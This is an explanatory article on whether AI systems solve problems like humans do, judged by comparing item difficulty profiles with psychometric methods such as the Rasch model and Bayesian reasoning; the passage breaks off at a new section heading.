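# Testing whether AI solves problems the way humans do by comparing which items each finds difficult

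## Difficulty profiles and what a match is meant to show

A difficulty profile is a list of how hard each question in a test is for one group of solvers. The methods for measuring difficulty come from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Psychologists and AI researchers give people and machines the same test and compare their profiles. When the profiles match, some researchers conclude that the people and the machines reason alike. In the review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) trace the idea of giving human tests to machines back to the 1960s, when Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests.

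### Items, scores and profiles

An *item* is one question or puzzle in a test. A *solver* is the person or machine that answers it, such as a schoolchild or a language model. *Ability* is how much of the relevant skill, such as reading or arithmetic, a solver has. Testers can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from the answers. *Difficulty* is a property of the item, and the simplest way to measure it is to count how many solvers in a group get the item wrong. Calling an item hard for a machine therefore means only that the machine often fails it, not that it strains to answer.

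Suppose a group of people and two programs, A and B, take a six-item test. Each program attempts every item many times so that, like the group, it has a percentage of correct answers for each item.

| Item | Humans | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 40% | 45% | 75% |
| 6 | 15% | 20% | 85% |
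| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

People, solver A and solver B have the same average score. The order of difficulty is also the same for people and solver A, with item 1 the easiest and item 6 the hardest. Solver B shows the opposite pattern. It does worst on item 1, which nearly everyone solves, and it solves item 6 in 85 percent of attempts, compared with 15 percent for people. The average doesn't reflect these differences because rearranging the six scores in a column would leave it unchanged.

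A correlation coefficient measures how two lists of numbers vary together. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Across the six items, solver A's percentages correlate with the human percentages at 0.99 and solver B's at −0.97.

He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, produced a similar contrast from real answers. They took students' responses to multiple-choice math questions and shuffled each student's right and wrong answers at random among the questions. Every student kept the same total, so the distribution of scores did not change, but the item difficulties in the shuffled data correlated with the original ones at only 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This shows that two groups can have identical scores, student for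 student, and unrelated difficulty profiles. We learn nothing new about students from the result, because shuffling cuts the link between an answer and its question and so more or less guarantees it.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Percentages have a drawback: they depend on who takes the test. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, gives the example of an item that 30 percent of a weak group and 80 percent of a strong group might solve. The item has not changed, yet one group's figures make it look hard and the other's make it look easy. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that deal with this by estimating solvers' abilities and items' properties together from right and wrong answers. The simplest of them carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

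P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the formula gives one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a solver has an even chance of success. If a solver's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, exp(−1) is 0.368 and the chance of success is 1/1.368, or about 73 percent. If it is one unit below, the chance is about 27 percent.

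The unit is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A 73 percent chance of success gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or about 1 logit. A gap of one percentage point is larger in logits near 0 or 100 percent than near 50. If we assume for simplicity that everyone in the human group above has an ability of 0, the six items have difficulties of −2.94, −1.73, −0.85, −0.20, 0.41 and 1.73. The ten percentage points between items 1 and 2 equal 1.21 logits, while the fifteen between items 3 and 4 equal only 0.65. This is reasonable because a drop from 95 to 85 percent triples the failure rate.

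Real groups mix strong and weak solvers, so a computer has to fit the model. Baker describes the process for a single item. The program starts with provisional values, compares the proportion of correct answers they predict at each ability level with the proportion testers observed, and adjusts the values until further changes barely improve the fit.

The two-parameter model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the item's *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. At a discrimination of 0.5, a one-unit advantage gives a 62 percent chance of success, compared with 73 percent at a discrimination of 1.

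Under the Rasch model, a more able group does better on every item but keeps the same difficulty profile. If the human group's ability rises by one logit, its percentages become 98, 94, 86, 77, 64 and 32, and the item difficulties do not change. This is *parameter invariance*, the assumption that an item keeps its relative difficulty whichever group answers it. Baker illustrates it with two groups, one with abilities below −1 and the other with abilities above +1. The curves for both groups give the item the same difficulty, −0.39. Baker generated the data to fit the model, so the example shows what invariance means but is not evidence that it holds for real groups.

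Because of this invariance, a machine could beat people on every item and still match their difficulty profile. But a difference in ability cannot explain why solver B's profile differs from the human one. Item 6 is 4.7 logits harder than item 1 for people, but 2.6 logits easier for solver B.

Invariance can fail even among people. He-Yueya and colleagues give the example of a math test taken by both native speakers and learners of English. A wordy problem might be harder for the learners than for native speakers of the same mathematical ability, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. Rupp, in *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*, calls it a myth that IRT models guarantee invariance; testers have to check for it. Baker adds that the item must measure the same trait in both groups, and that the test must suit the population taking it. Testers cannot safely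 assume either condition when the second group consists of language models. Ye and colleagues raise the same concern under the name construct equivalence, asking whether an attribute that a test measures in humans means the same thing in a machine.

### From shared difficulty to shared working

Two solvers can give the same answers by different means. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s program that kept up convincing conversations by fitting people's sentences into templates. Its designer did not intend it to understand language. Following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, the book calls two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Psychologists want theories that are strongly equivalent to the mind, which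 matching answers alone cannot establish.

Difficulty seems to offer evidence of how a solver works because it depends partly on the procedure used. Someone who adds column by column should find 58 + 67 harder than 52 + 41, since only the first sum requires carrying. A solver that looks up stored totals has no such reason to do worse on it. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller describes the test that Pylyshyn based on this idea in 1978. The researcher ranks arithmetic problems by their complexity in the model, for instance by the number of elementary operations each one takes, and then by how long people need to solve them or how often they err. Agreement between the two rankings confirms the theory, and disagreement counts against it.

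The textbook describes a 2022 study in which Dawson applied this reasoning to probability learning. Dawson trained perceptrons, very simple artificial neural networks, to estimate the chance of a reward from combinations of cues. The networks did very badly in one condition, where the signal was the presence of exactly one of two cues and the reward was unlikely. People who then learned the task were more accurate in the conditions where the networks had done well, and Dawson proposed the perceptron as a plausible model of human probability learning. However, the study used two kinds of rule and two levels of probability, so the difficulty profile has only four conditions, which is little evidence for a claim about mechanism.

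The strongest argument for treating a match as evidence of a shared method starts from the fact that every method has weak points, which make particular items hard. Solvers that use the same method should therefore struggle with the same items. Chance becomes a poor explanation for agreement as the number of items grows. Even six items can be ranked in 720 orders, so a random ranking would match the human one only once in 720 tries on average. Agreement that close needs a common cause. A shared method is an obvious candidate, but something in the items themselves could also be responsible.

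It is safer to infer shared errors from a shared strategy than the reverse. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call consistent errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. They tested whether people and convolutional neural networks, a type of image classifier, got the same individual pictures wrong. The networks agreed closely with one another, but their agreement with people was little better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the networks probably use very different strategies. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) makes the riskier inference. It reports that networks trained with labeled images and networks trained without labels failed on the same pictures, and takes this as "an indicator for highly similar strategies".

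A recent study of language models draws both kinds of conclusion. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) had seven small models predict the output of short programs, many of them deliberately obscured, and compared their results with those of 50 computer science students. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the items, was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four models trained in step-by-step reasoning and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three. Le and colleagues infer that "fundamentally different processes" drive the failures of those three. The closest match came from a model that succeeded in about 4 percent of its attempts, or roughly one in 25 for each item, so its profile rests on very few correct answers.

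### Who wants the answer

Cognitive scientists want to know whether a machine can serve as a theory of some part of the mind. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and 31 language models on seven kinds of sentence that are easy to misread. One kind is the garden-path sentence, whose opening invites a wrong reading, as in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Asked whether the man hunted the deer, many readers wrongly answer yes. Human accuracy ranged from 13 to 42 percent across the seven kinds. Larger models tended to have an order of difficulty closer to the human one, and OpenAI's o4-mini reached a rank correlation of 0.93. This figure probably overstates the resemblance, because it is the best of 31 results and compares only seven kinds of sentence. Amouyal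 and colleagues warn that humans and models may struggle with the same structures in different ways.

Test designers have a more practical interest, which is finding out how hard a new item is. According to *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), this has traditionally required answers from real students. The paper trains a language model to simulate the answers of students at different levels of ability. For this purpose a matching profile is enough, however the model produces it. Other researchers skip the simulated answers and ask a model to rate an item's difficulty directly. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tests this on items from a large reading and writing test. The best model, GPT-4.1, had an agreement of 0.578 with the real difficulty levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The more advanced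 GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) likewise finds that larger models are not reliably closer to students, and that models instead converge on a shared consensus. Both results concern a model's judgment of what other solvers find difficult, not which items the model itself gets wrong.

That pattern matters to people who have to predict where an AI system will fail, because if machines found the same things hard as humans do, human difficulty would show where a system needs watching. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) suggests that human difficulty is a poor guide. It compares IRT difficulties for language models with several human-based measures. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the correlations are positive but weak. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set that covers many academic subjects, most are around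 zero or negative. He-Yueya and colleagues cite a case from 2023 in which GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 29 than when it was a common one such as 100. People count about equally well in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from human results.

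## What a match can and cannot prove

People and a machine may find the same items hard because they share a *mechanism*, meaning the representations and steps a solver uses to get from the item to the answer. Or the hard items may simply be longer, and length may make an item harder for any solver. A match supports a shared mechanism only to the extent that rival explanations like this one predict a weaker match, so researchers should work out what each explanation predicts before collecting data.

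### How far a match should move a belief

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a language model solves a set of puzzles by the same mechanism as humans. She counts a correlation above 0.5 between the model's difficulty profile and the human one as a match. She expects a match with 80 percent probability if the mechanism is shared and 60 percent if a rival explanation is true. In 1,000 such cases, 200 would involve a shared mechanism, and 160 of those would produce a match. Of the other 800, 480 would also produce one. Only 160 of the 640 matches would come from a shared mechanism, so finding a match should raise her estimate from 20 percent to 25 percent.

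The general formula is Bayes' rule, in which the *prior* is her belief before the finding:

new belief = prior × P(finding if shared) / [prior × P(finding if shared) + (1 − prior) × P(finding if rival)]

| Finding | Probability under a shared mechanism | Probability under a rival | Belief afterward, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Correlation of 0.5 or less | 0.2 | 0.4 | 11% |
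| A more selective finding | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |
| No such selective finding | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10% |

The selective finding might be that people and the model give the same unusual wrong answers. Under a shared mechanism, this is less likely than a correlation above 0.5, yet it would triple her original belief in a shared mechanism because the rival explanation seldom produces it. The strength of each result as evidence is its probability under a shared mechanism divided by its probability under the rival explanation, which is 1.3 for the correlation and 6 for the selective finding.

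The prior is a matter of judgment, but the correlation is weak evidence whichever prior is chosen. A prior of 50 percent, for example, would rise only to 57. The probability of the correlation under a rival is easier to estimate, because researchers can run the rival and measure its fit. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends comparing a model's fit to human data with the fit of other models and simple statistical baselines. If a formula that uses only the length of each item also correlates with the human profile above 0.5, a language model's correlation of that size is poor evidence of human reasoning.

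Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, make the same point about psychological theories with adjustable values. To judge a theory that fits the data, a reader also needs to know what it could not have fitted, how much the data vary, and whether other results were plausible. A claim that AI and humans share a mechanism can be just as adjustable if the researcher is free to try another model, prompt or measure of agreement until the profiles match. Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six, including Kepler's. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three from outside psychology clearly ruled out some results, so the data could have contradicted them, and that the three from psychology were flawed.

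### Same answers, same steps, same material

The claim that a machine reasons like a person can mean at least three things. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The *computational* level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and steps the system uses, and the *implementation* level concerns how those are physically realized. For bird flight, the computational level covers aerodynamics, the algorithmic level covers patterns of flapping and soaring, and the implementation level covers muscles, bones and feathers.

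*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the implementation level with a sorting task, which could be done in Python on a MacBook, in C++ on a PC or by a person with index cards. All three might follow the same algorithm, but two people with the same cards might follow different ones. One person inserts each card into its place among the cards already sorted, comparing it with them one at a time from the highest down. Sorting eight cards this way takes 7 comparisons if they start in order and 28 if they start in reverse. Another person sorts the cards in pairs, merges the pairs into fours and then merges the fours, which takes 12 comparisons from either starting order.

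Both people end up with the same sorted pile, but if each comparison carries a small risk of error, reversed piles are harder than ordered ones for the first person and no harder for the second. Difficulty can therefore distinguish these two methods, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. A third person might go through the pile repeatedly, swapping neighboring cards that are out of order, and stop when no swaps remain. An efficient version of this method also takes 7 comparisons for an ordered pile and 28 for a reversed one.

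Different mechanisms or materials can produce the same behavior, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two clocks that look identical from the outside and both tell the time. One contains clockwork and the other a microchip, so opening the second would not show how the first works.

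Guest and Martin argue that researchers who use neural networks as models of the brain often overlook this. The researchers assume that any model that correlates with human data does what humans do, so when their model correlates, they conclude that it does what humans do. The conclusion follows, but the clocks show that the assumption is false. A model that does what humans do will correlate with human data, but inferring the mechanism from the correlation on that basis is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained when someone may have washed it.

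The fallacy is treating the conclusion as certain. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form, and that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. Bayes' rule has the same limitation. It starts from the correct conditional, the chance of a match given a shared mechanism, but it leaves out any rival explanation that nobody has thought of. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes such a case. Cognitive scientists took certain behavior as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Modern neural networks show similar behavior, which undermines much of that evidence.

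The clock comparison is unfair in one way. The two clocks agree because their makers built both to show the correct time, but a difficulty profile also records failures. A clockwork clock may run slow as its spring winds down, and a digital clock can't fail that way, so failures can be evidence of how something works. Ku and colleagues describe evidence of this kind for people and AI models. If a system processes several objects at once and represents each as a combination of features, objects that share features should interfere with one another. People sometimes misremember a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. Models that handle both images and text make similar errors, at rates predicted by the potential for interference. Ku and colleagues infer that people and these models both rely on parallel processing of combined features. This is better evidence than a correlation alone,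 because the theory implied in advance which scenes should cause errors.

Some philosophers have concluded from multiple realizability that psychology can do without neuroscience. Bechtel and Mundale (1999) accepted that this conclusion would follow, but rejected multiple realizability because neuroscience clearly does matter to psychology. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) instead denies that the conclusion follows. This seems right for comparisons between people and machines, because if many mechanisms can produce the same difficulty profile, there is more reason to look inside the machine.

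### Why functionalists count behavior

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, which is how it relates to inputs, behavior and other mental states. What the system is made of doesn't matter in itself. So for a functionalist, a difference at the implementation level is no objection to saying that a machine reasons as people do, and similar behavior is evidence that it does, because behavior is part of the role. Functionalists can add that people judge one another's reasoning from words and actions, without inspecting brains. But people also know that they share a biology, which gives them a high prior that others reason as they do, and they have no such prior for a language model.

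Several critics argue that similar behavior in people and language models doesn't license conclusions about how either processes a sentence. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that the disagreement is partly about the prior, or how confidently one should expect the two to converge. Someone who thinks the demands of language push any capable system toward similar processing will start with a high prior, so a match will leave them fairly confident that people and models process sentences similarly.

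Even under functionalism, though, matching behavior is not enough to show that a model solves problems the way humans do, because a mental state's causal role also includes its relations to other internal states. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes Binz and colleagues for assuming functionalism without defending it in their work on Centaur, a language model they trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026), it often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading. This suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean.

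Richardson and colleagues nevertheless consider it too strict to require the same algorithm and basic operations. A language model is unlikely to share either with a brain. They propose an intermediate standard based on seven features of the problem-solving process, such as revising failed attempts and responding to feedback. A difficulty profile doesn't test this standard directly, because it records only whether the final answers were right.

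*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that measures of process separate people from current AI models better than outputs do. Training a model directly on these measures brought it closest to people, but the advantage largely disappeared on other tasks. So even a match in process may hold only on the task where the model learned it.

### Whether a mismatch proves more

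Mismatches appear to be more decisive than matches, because if a shared mechanism guaranteed matching profiles, one clear mismatch would refute it, while no number of matches could prove it. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) draws on Guest and Martin to apply this reasoning to the failures of neural networks. Guest and Martin observe that researchers seldom do so. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no person can see. Researchers usually respond by proposing to retrain or redesign the network, and they continue to use it as a model of human vision. Guest and Martin think it is inconsistent to accept matches as proof but not mismatches as refutation.

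However, a shared mechanism rarely guarantees a match, and a mismatch is decisive evidence against one only if a shared mechanism would have made a match very likely. The researcher in the example above assigned a probability of 0.2 to a correlation of 0.5 or less, even if the mechanism was shared. Finding such a correlation therefore lowers her belief in a shared mechanism only from 20 percent to 11 percent. If she had assigned it a probability of 0.01, her belief would have fallen below 1 percent.

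A model can use the same mechanism as people but find different items difficult. For example, people see a colored-grid puzzle as a picture, while a language model receives it as rows of numbers. The model may apply the same rules as people and still fail on large grids because it loses track of the columns. If such problems raise the probability of a mismatch under a shared mechanism to 0.4, the same as under the rival hypothesis, a mismatch gives a researcher no reason to change her belief about which hypothesis is true.

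Robinson, Williams and colleagues give an example in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*. Coffee makes some people jittery, so people may do worse at a game meant to measure alertness after drinking it. Lower scores wouldn't refute the theory that coffee makes people alert, because the game may be a bad measure. In *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) find that the logical link between psychological theories and their tests is often weak.

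Differences in instructions can have the same effect. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) calls for matched testing conditions and discusses a dispute over how well models handle sentences nested inside other sentences. Lakretz and colleagues suggested in 2022 that models such as GPT-2 have a fundamental limitation with these sentences that people don't have. Lampinen objected in 2023 that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had not.

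A mismatch is much stronger evidence when a rival explanation predicted it. Ku and colleagues describe one such prediction by McCoy and colleagues. Because language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this should make no difference. This explains why GPT-4 counted correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 percent of the time when it was 29, a less common number. Format and instructions can't explain the gap, because they were the same for both numbers. GPT-4 also decoded a simple cipher 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, compared with 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. This second result is weaker evidence of a difference from humans, because people also guess likely words from context.

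### Scoring structure and performance separately

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy and Metaphors* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) tries to avoid inferring a system's mechanism from its performance by scoring the two separately. It uses a framework called the Minimal Cognitive Grid to rate four kinds of system. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) finds analogies by aligning the relations in two situations, and CogSketch applies SME to drawings. METCL generates metaphors by combining concepts according to logical rules. The fourth kind is large language models, mostly from 2020 to 2024.

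The structural score depends on six principles from two psychological theories of analogy and metaphor. One principle is that each element of one situation may correspond to at most one element of the other. A system gets 0.3 points for implementing each of two principles and 0.1 for each of the other four. SME implements one of the 0.3-point principles and three of the 0.1-point principles, so it scores 0.6, which becomes 0.606 after rescaling.

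The performance score averages two parts. The accuracy part is 1/(1 + gap), where the gap is the difference between the system's proportion of correct answers and the human proportion. The error part is 1 if the system reproduces human error patterns and 0 if it doesn't. The grid also allows for response times, but Donvito and Lieto had none to enter. A third score, generality, covers the system's range of abilities. The overall score gives structure half the weight, and performance and generality a quarter each.

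| System | Structure | Generality | Performance match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models (average) | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

Separating structure from performance is a good idea, but the scores are fragile. Donvito and Lieto intend the error part to reflect whether a system fails on the same items that people find hard, but a yes-or-no score loses most of the detail about how difficulty varies across items. A single entry can also reverse a ranking. They describe the errors of Llama, a language model, on a test of visual patterns as similar to people's, yet score them as different. Changing that entry would raise Llama's performance match from 0.436 to about 0.94, above CogSketch's score, which is based on a single test.

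Missing data can raise a score too. The language model Flan-T5 got 45 percent on a test of story analogies, where people got 86 percent. Its score was still 0.711, far higher than Llama's, because Donvito and Lieto had no error data for it and used accuracy alone. The accuracy formula is also lenient, since it would give 0.5 to a system that got every item wrong where people got every item right.

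The structural score also depends partly on behavior. The language models get their only structural point for projecting new inferences from one situation to another. Donvito and Lieto state that the models don't implement this principle as the theory defines it, but award the point because the models' behavior is equivalent. They also write that METCL satisfies the principle, but give METCL a 0 for it. Even a perfect structural score would show only that a system follows particular theories of human analogy, which may be wrong.

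The systems' order on structure stays the same when the weight of any one principle changes by 30 percent, but their overall order is less stable. If all three scores count equally and sensory and motor skills make up a fifth of generality instead of half, the language models overtake METCL, by 0.496 to 0.440. Donvito and Lieto call this outcome paradoxical and take it as a reason to prefer their original weights. That reasoning is circular if the grid is meant to show which systems resemble people. Anyone who uses the grid would do better to report the separate scores without the total.

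Besides a shared mechanism, the main possible explanations for a match are item features, shortcuts, remembered answers and fitting to the test. None of these scores measures how likely a match would be under any of those alternatives.

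## Choosing items and collecting human and machine answers

A researcher who wants to compare difficulty profiles should start by choosing the human sample, because items can differ in measured difficulty only if some people fail them. Suppose two items have difficulties of −1 and 0 logits. In a group with an ability of 0 logits, 73 percent of people solve the first item and 50 percent solve the second. In a group with an ability of 4, 99.3 percent solve the first and 98.2 percent solve the second. Among 100 such people, the gap is about one person, which could easily be chance. The sample therefore needs a spread of ability, including people who fail some of the easier items.

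The human sample also needs to be large enough to estimate how hard each item is. If half of all people can solve an item, the percentage who solve it in a sample of 50 will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and in a sample of 300 by about 3. The choice of people also determines whose difficulties the profile describes, since medical students and patients would struggle with different questions on a medical exam.

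The items should then cover the range of difficulty for that sample. In *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026) chose theirs from a Dutch online learning system with 8,597 math tasks for primary schools. They kept only tasks with more than 300 answers, split those in each of six areas into four equal-sized groups by difficulty, and drew 15 from each group. This guarantees some hard items, but most of the chosen items are still easy because most tasks in the system are easy and each quarter of them contributes equally. To cover the scale evenly, a researcher could instead form one group for every 20 percentage points of difficulty and draw equally from each.

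People and machines should also answer under the same rules. If students take an arithmetic test without calculators, the model should not be able to run code. Multiple-choice items need the same options for both, because guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time and the Rasch formula does not account for guessing. Length limits can also distort difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, let reasoning models write up to 512 tokens, or units of text, per question. If a model runs out of space before it answers and the researcher counts that as a failure, items with long solutions will look hard even if the model could have solved them.

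### What counts as one machine respondent

Researchers have to decide what counts as one machine respondent, the equivalent of one person in the human data. This choice determines what varies between machine respondents.

| Machine respondent | What varies | What the profile describes |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training, design and ability | The models in the sample |
| Repeated runs of one model | Random choices in generating text | How reliably one model solves each item |
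| Prompted personas | The instructions | How one model imitates different people |
| Sizes of one model family | Mainly ability | How difficulty changes with size |

A model's answers to the same item can differ between runs because it usually picks each token partly at random. Repeated runs therefore help measure how often the model solves an item. If it solves an item half the time, the estimate will typically be off by 11 percentage points with 20 runs and by 5 with 100. But all the runs come from the same network with the same training, so 20 runs are like one student taking a test 20 times. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting runs as independent participants makes results look more certain than they are.

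A standard formula for clustered data shows by how much. Let r be the share of the variation in answers to an item that comes from differences between models, with the rest coming from differences between runs of the same model. For a claim about models in general, n runs of one model are worth only this many answers from separate models:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, 20 runs count as only 1.9 separate models, and adding more runs can never raise this above 2. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning the sample size around the number of independent units rather than the number of responses.

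Using different models helps, but they aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of many models. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9 percent. More accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 91 percent. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

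Models of different sizes from one family vary in ability, which makes them more like a human sample. But they share much of their training, so they probably share many errors. The smallest models can be too weak to be informative. Llama2-7B, for example, got 23 percent of the math items right on the SAT, a US college admission test. That is about what guessing among four options would give, and guesses contain no information about which items are difficult.

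In most cases it is best to run each model many times, calculate one profile per model, and treat the models as the sample.

### Asking a model to act as a student

A single model can produce hundreds of prompted personas, but like repeated runs, they are not independent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) advises against treating different characters simulated on one model as if they were. Personas also often fail to change the model's ability. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, telling a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 94.6 percent of medical exam questions right without a persona and 93.9 percent as a weak student.

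More detailed instructions work better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 math items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test given to representative samples of US students. They prompted ten models to play students at the test's four official skill levels. With 300 simulated students per grade, the success rates from Gemma-2-9b, a small Google model, correlated with those of real students at 0.69 in grade 4, 0.61 in grade 8 and 0.74 in grade 12. With only 50 simulated students, the grade 4 correlation was 0.62. Giving those 50 a variety of first names raised it to 0.72, though the researchers don't know why.

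They conclude that models with weaker math skills make better simulated students. Gemma-2-9b solved 72 percent of the items when it answered as itself, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 93 percent and matched students less well in grades 4 and 12. But Llama-3-8b and Gemma-3-27b had similar accuracy, 81 and 83 percent, and Llama's correlations were between 0.42 and 0.44 while Gemma's were all above 0.70. The model family seems to matter at least as much as ability. The simulated students also made different mistakes from real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31 to 47 percent of items, compared with a quarter to a third for a wrong option picked at random.

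In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated answers are usually too accurate, because developers train models to be correct, and too uniform. They tried to fix both problems by specifying which skills each simulated student had. Their test had 15 fraction-subtraction items, which 536 middle-school students had taken. The items drew on five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and having or lacking each skill gives 32 possible profiles. The best result came from Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on. Its rank correlation between simulated and human item difficulty rose from 0.24 without profiles to 0.86 with randomly chosen ones, and to 0.90 when the profiles were as common as in the human data.

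Describing a student's weaknesses in the prompt is a useful way to estimate the difficulty of new items, but it provides little evidence about whether the model reasons like a student. If the prompt states that a student can't borrow in subtraction, items that require borrowing become hard for the model because of that instruction, so much of the resemblance to human results comes from the prompt.

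### When a model solves everything

A model that gets every item right has no accuracy profile, because all the items are equally easy for it. This *ceiling problem* is now common on older tests. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, from 2025, tested 21 models, ranging from Llama2-7B to GPT-5, on four sets of items: the US medical licensing exam (667 items), a Cambridge test of English reading (793), and the verbal and math parts of the SAT (1,338 and 1,385). GPT-5 got 98 percent of the verbal SAT items right, missing about 32 and leaving the other 1,306 tied as equally easy.

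The study treats the 21 models as a class of students and fits a Rasch model to their answers. On 76 percent of the medical exam's items, at least 90 percent of the models answered correctly, meaning no more than two failed. When everyone answers every item, an item's Rasch difficulty depends only on how many solvers got it right, so these items can have only three different difficulties. The correlation with human difficulty was 0.13.

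*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* presents the low correlation between human and machine difficulty as a divergence in thinking, and points to items that are hard for people but trivial for models. Among the third of medical items that people found hardest, 70 percent were solved by at least 90 percent of the models. On SAT math the figure was 32 percent. The reverse was rare, with most models failing at most 1.3 percent of the items that people found easiest. But a group of senior doctors might produce much the same pattern on the medical exam, solving most of the hard items and almost never failing an easy one. High ability makes it hard to see which items a group finds harder, without necessarily changing which ones they are, so the low correlation is weak evidence of different reasoning.

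Researchers have several ways around the ceiling, and each changes what they are studying.

Using harder items keeps the model the same but changes the test. The new items may require different skills, and if most people fail them, human scores will vary too little to show which items people find harder. The researcher may then need expert participants, who can differ from ordinary people in which items they find difficult. Choosing items because the model failed them once is also risky, since some of those failures happened by chance and won't recur.

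Weaker models make enough errors on the original test to show which items are difficult for them. But the result applies only to those models, and a stronger model may solve the items differently.

**Answer probabilities** can separate items that a model gets right, since it might give the correct option a probability of 0.99 on one multiple-choice item and 0.55 on another. Xiong and colleagues tested 13 openly available models on the US medical licensing items and on 528 items from an exam for physician assistants. For the best model on each measure, the probability of the correct option had a rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.33 on the first exam and 0.39 on the second, ignoring the sign, while scoring answers right or wrong gave 0.27 on both. Part of this advantage arises because a right-or-wrong score has only two values and can't put hundreds of items in order. The probability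 also measures the model's uncertainty rather than its errors, so researchers should compare it with human confidence as well as human errors.

Researchers can make a model fail again by **limiting how much it reasons** before it answers, but this may remove the process they want to study. In the program-reading test by Le and colleagues, it was the models trained in step-by-step reasoning whose difficulties resembled people's.

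### Rating difficulty is a different task

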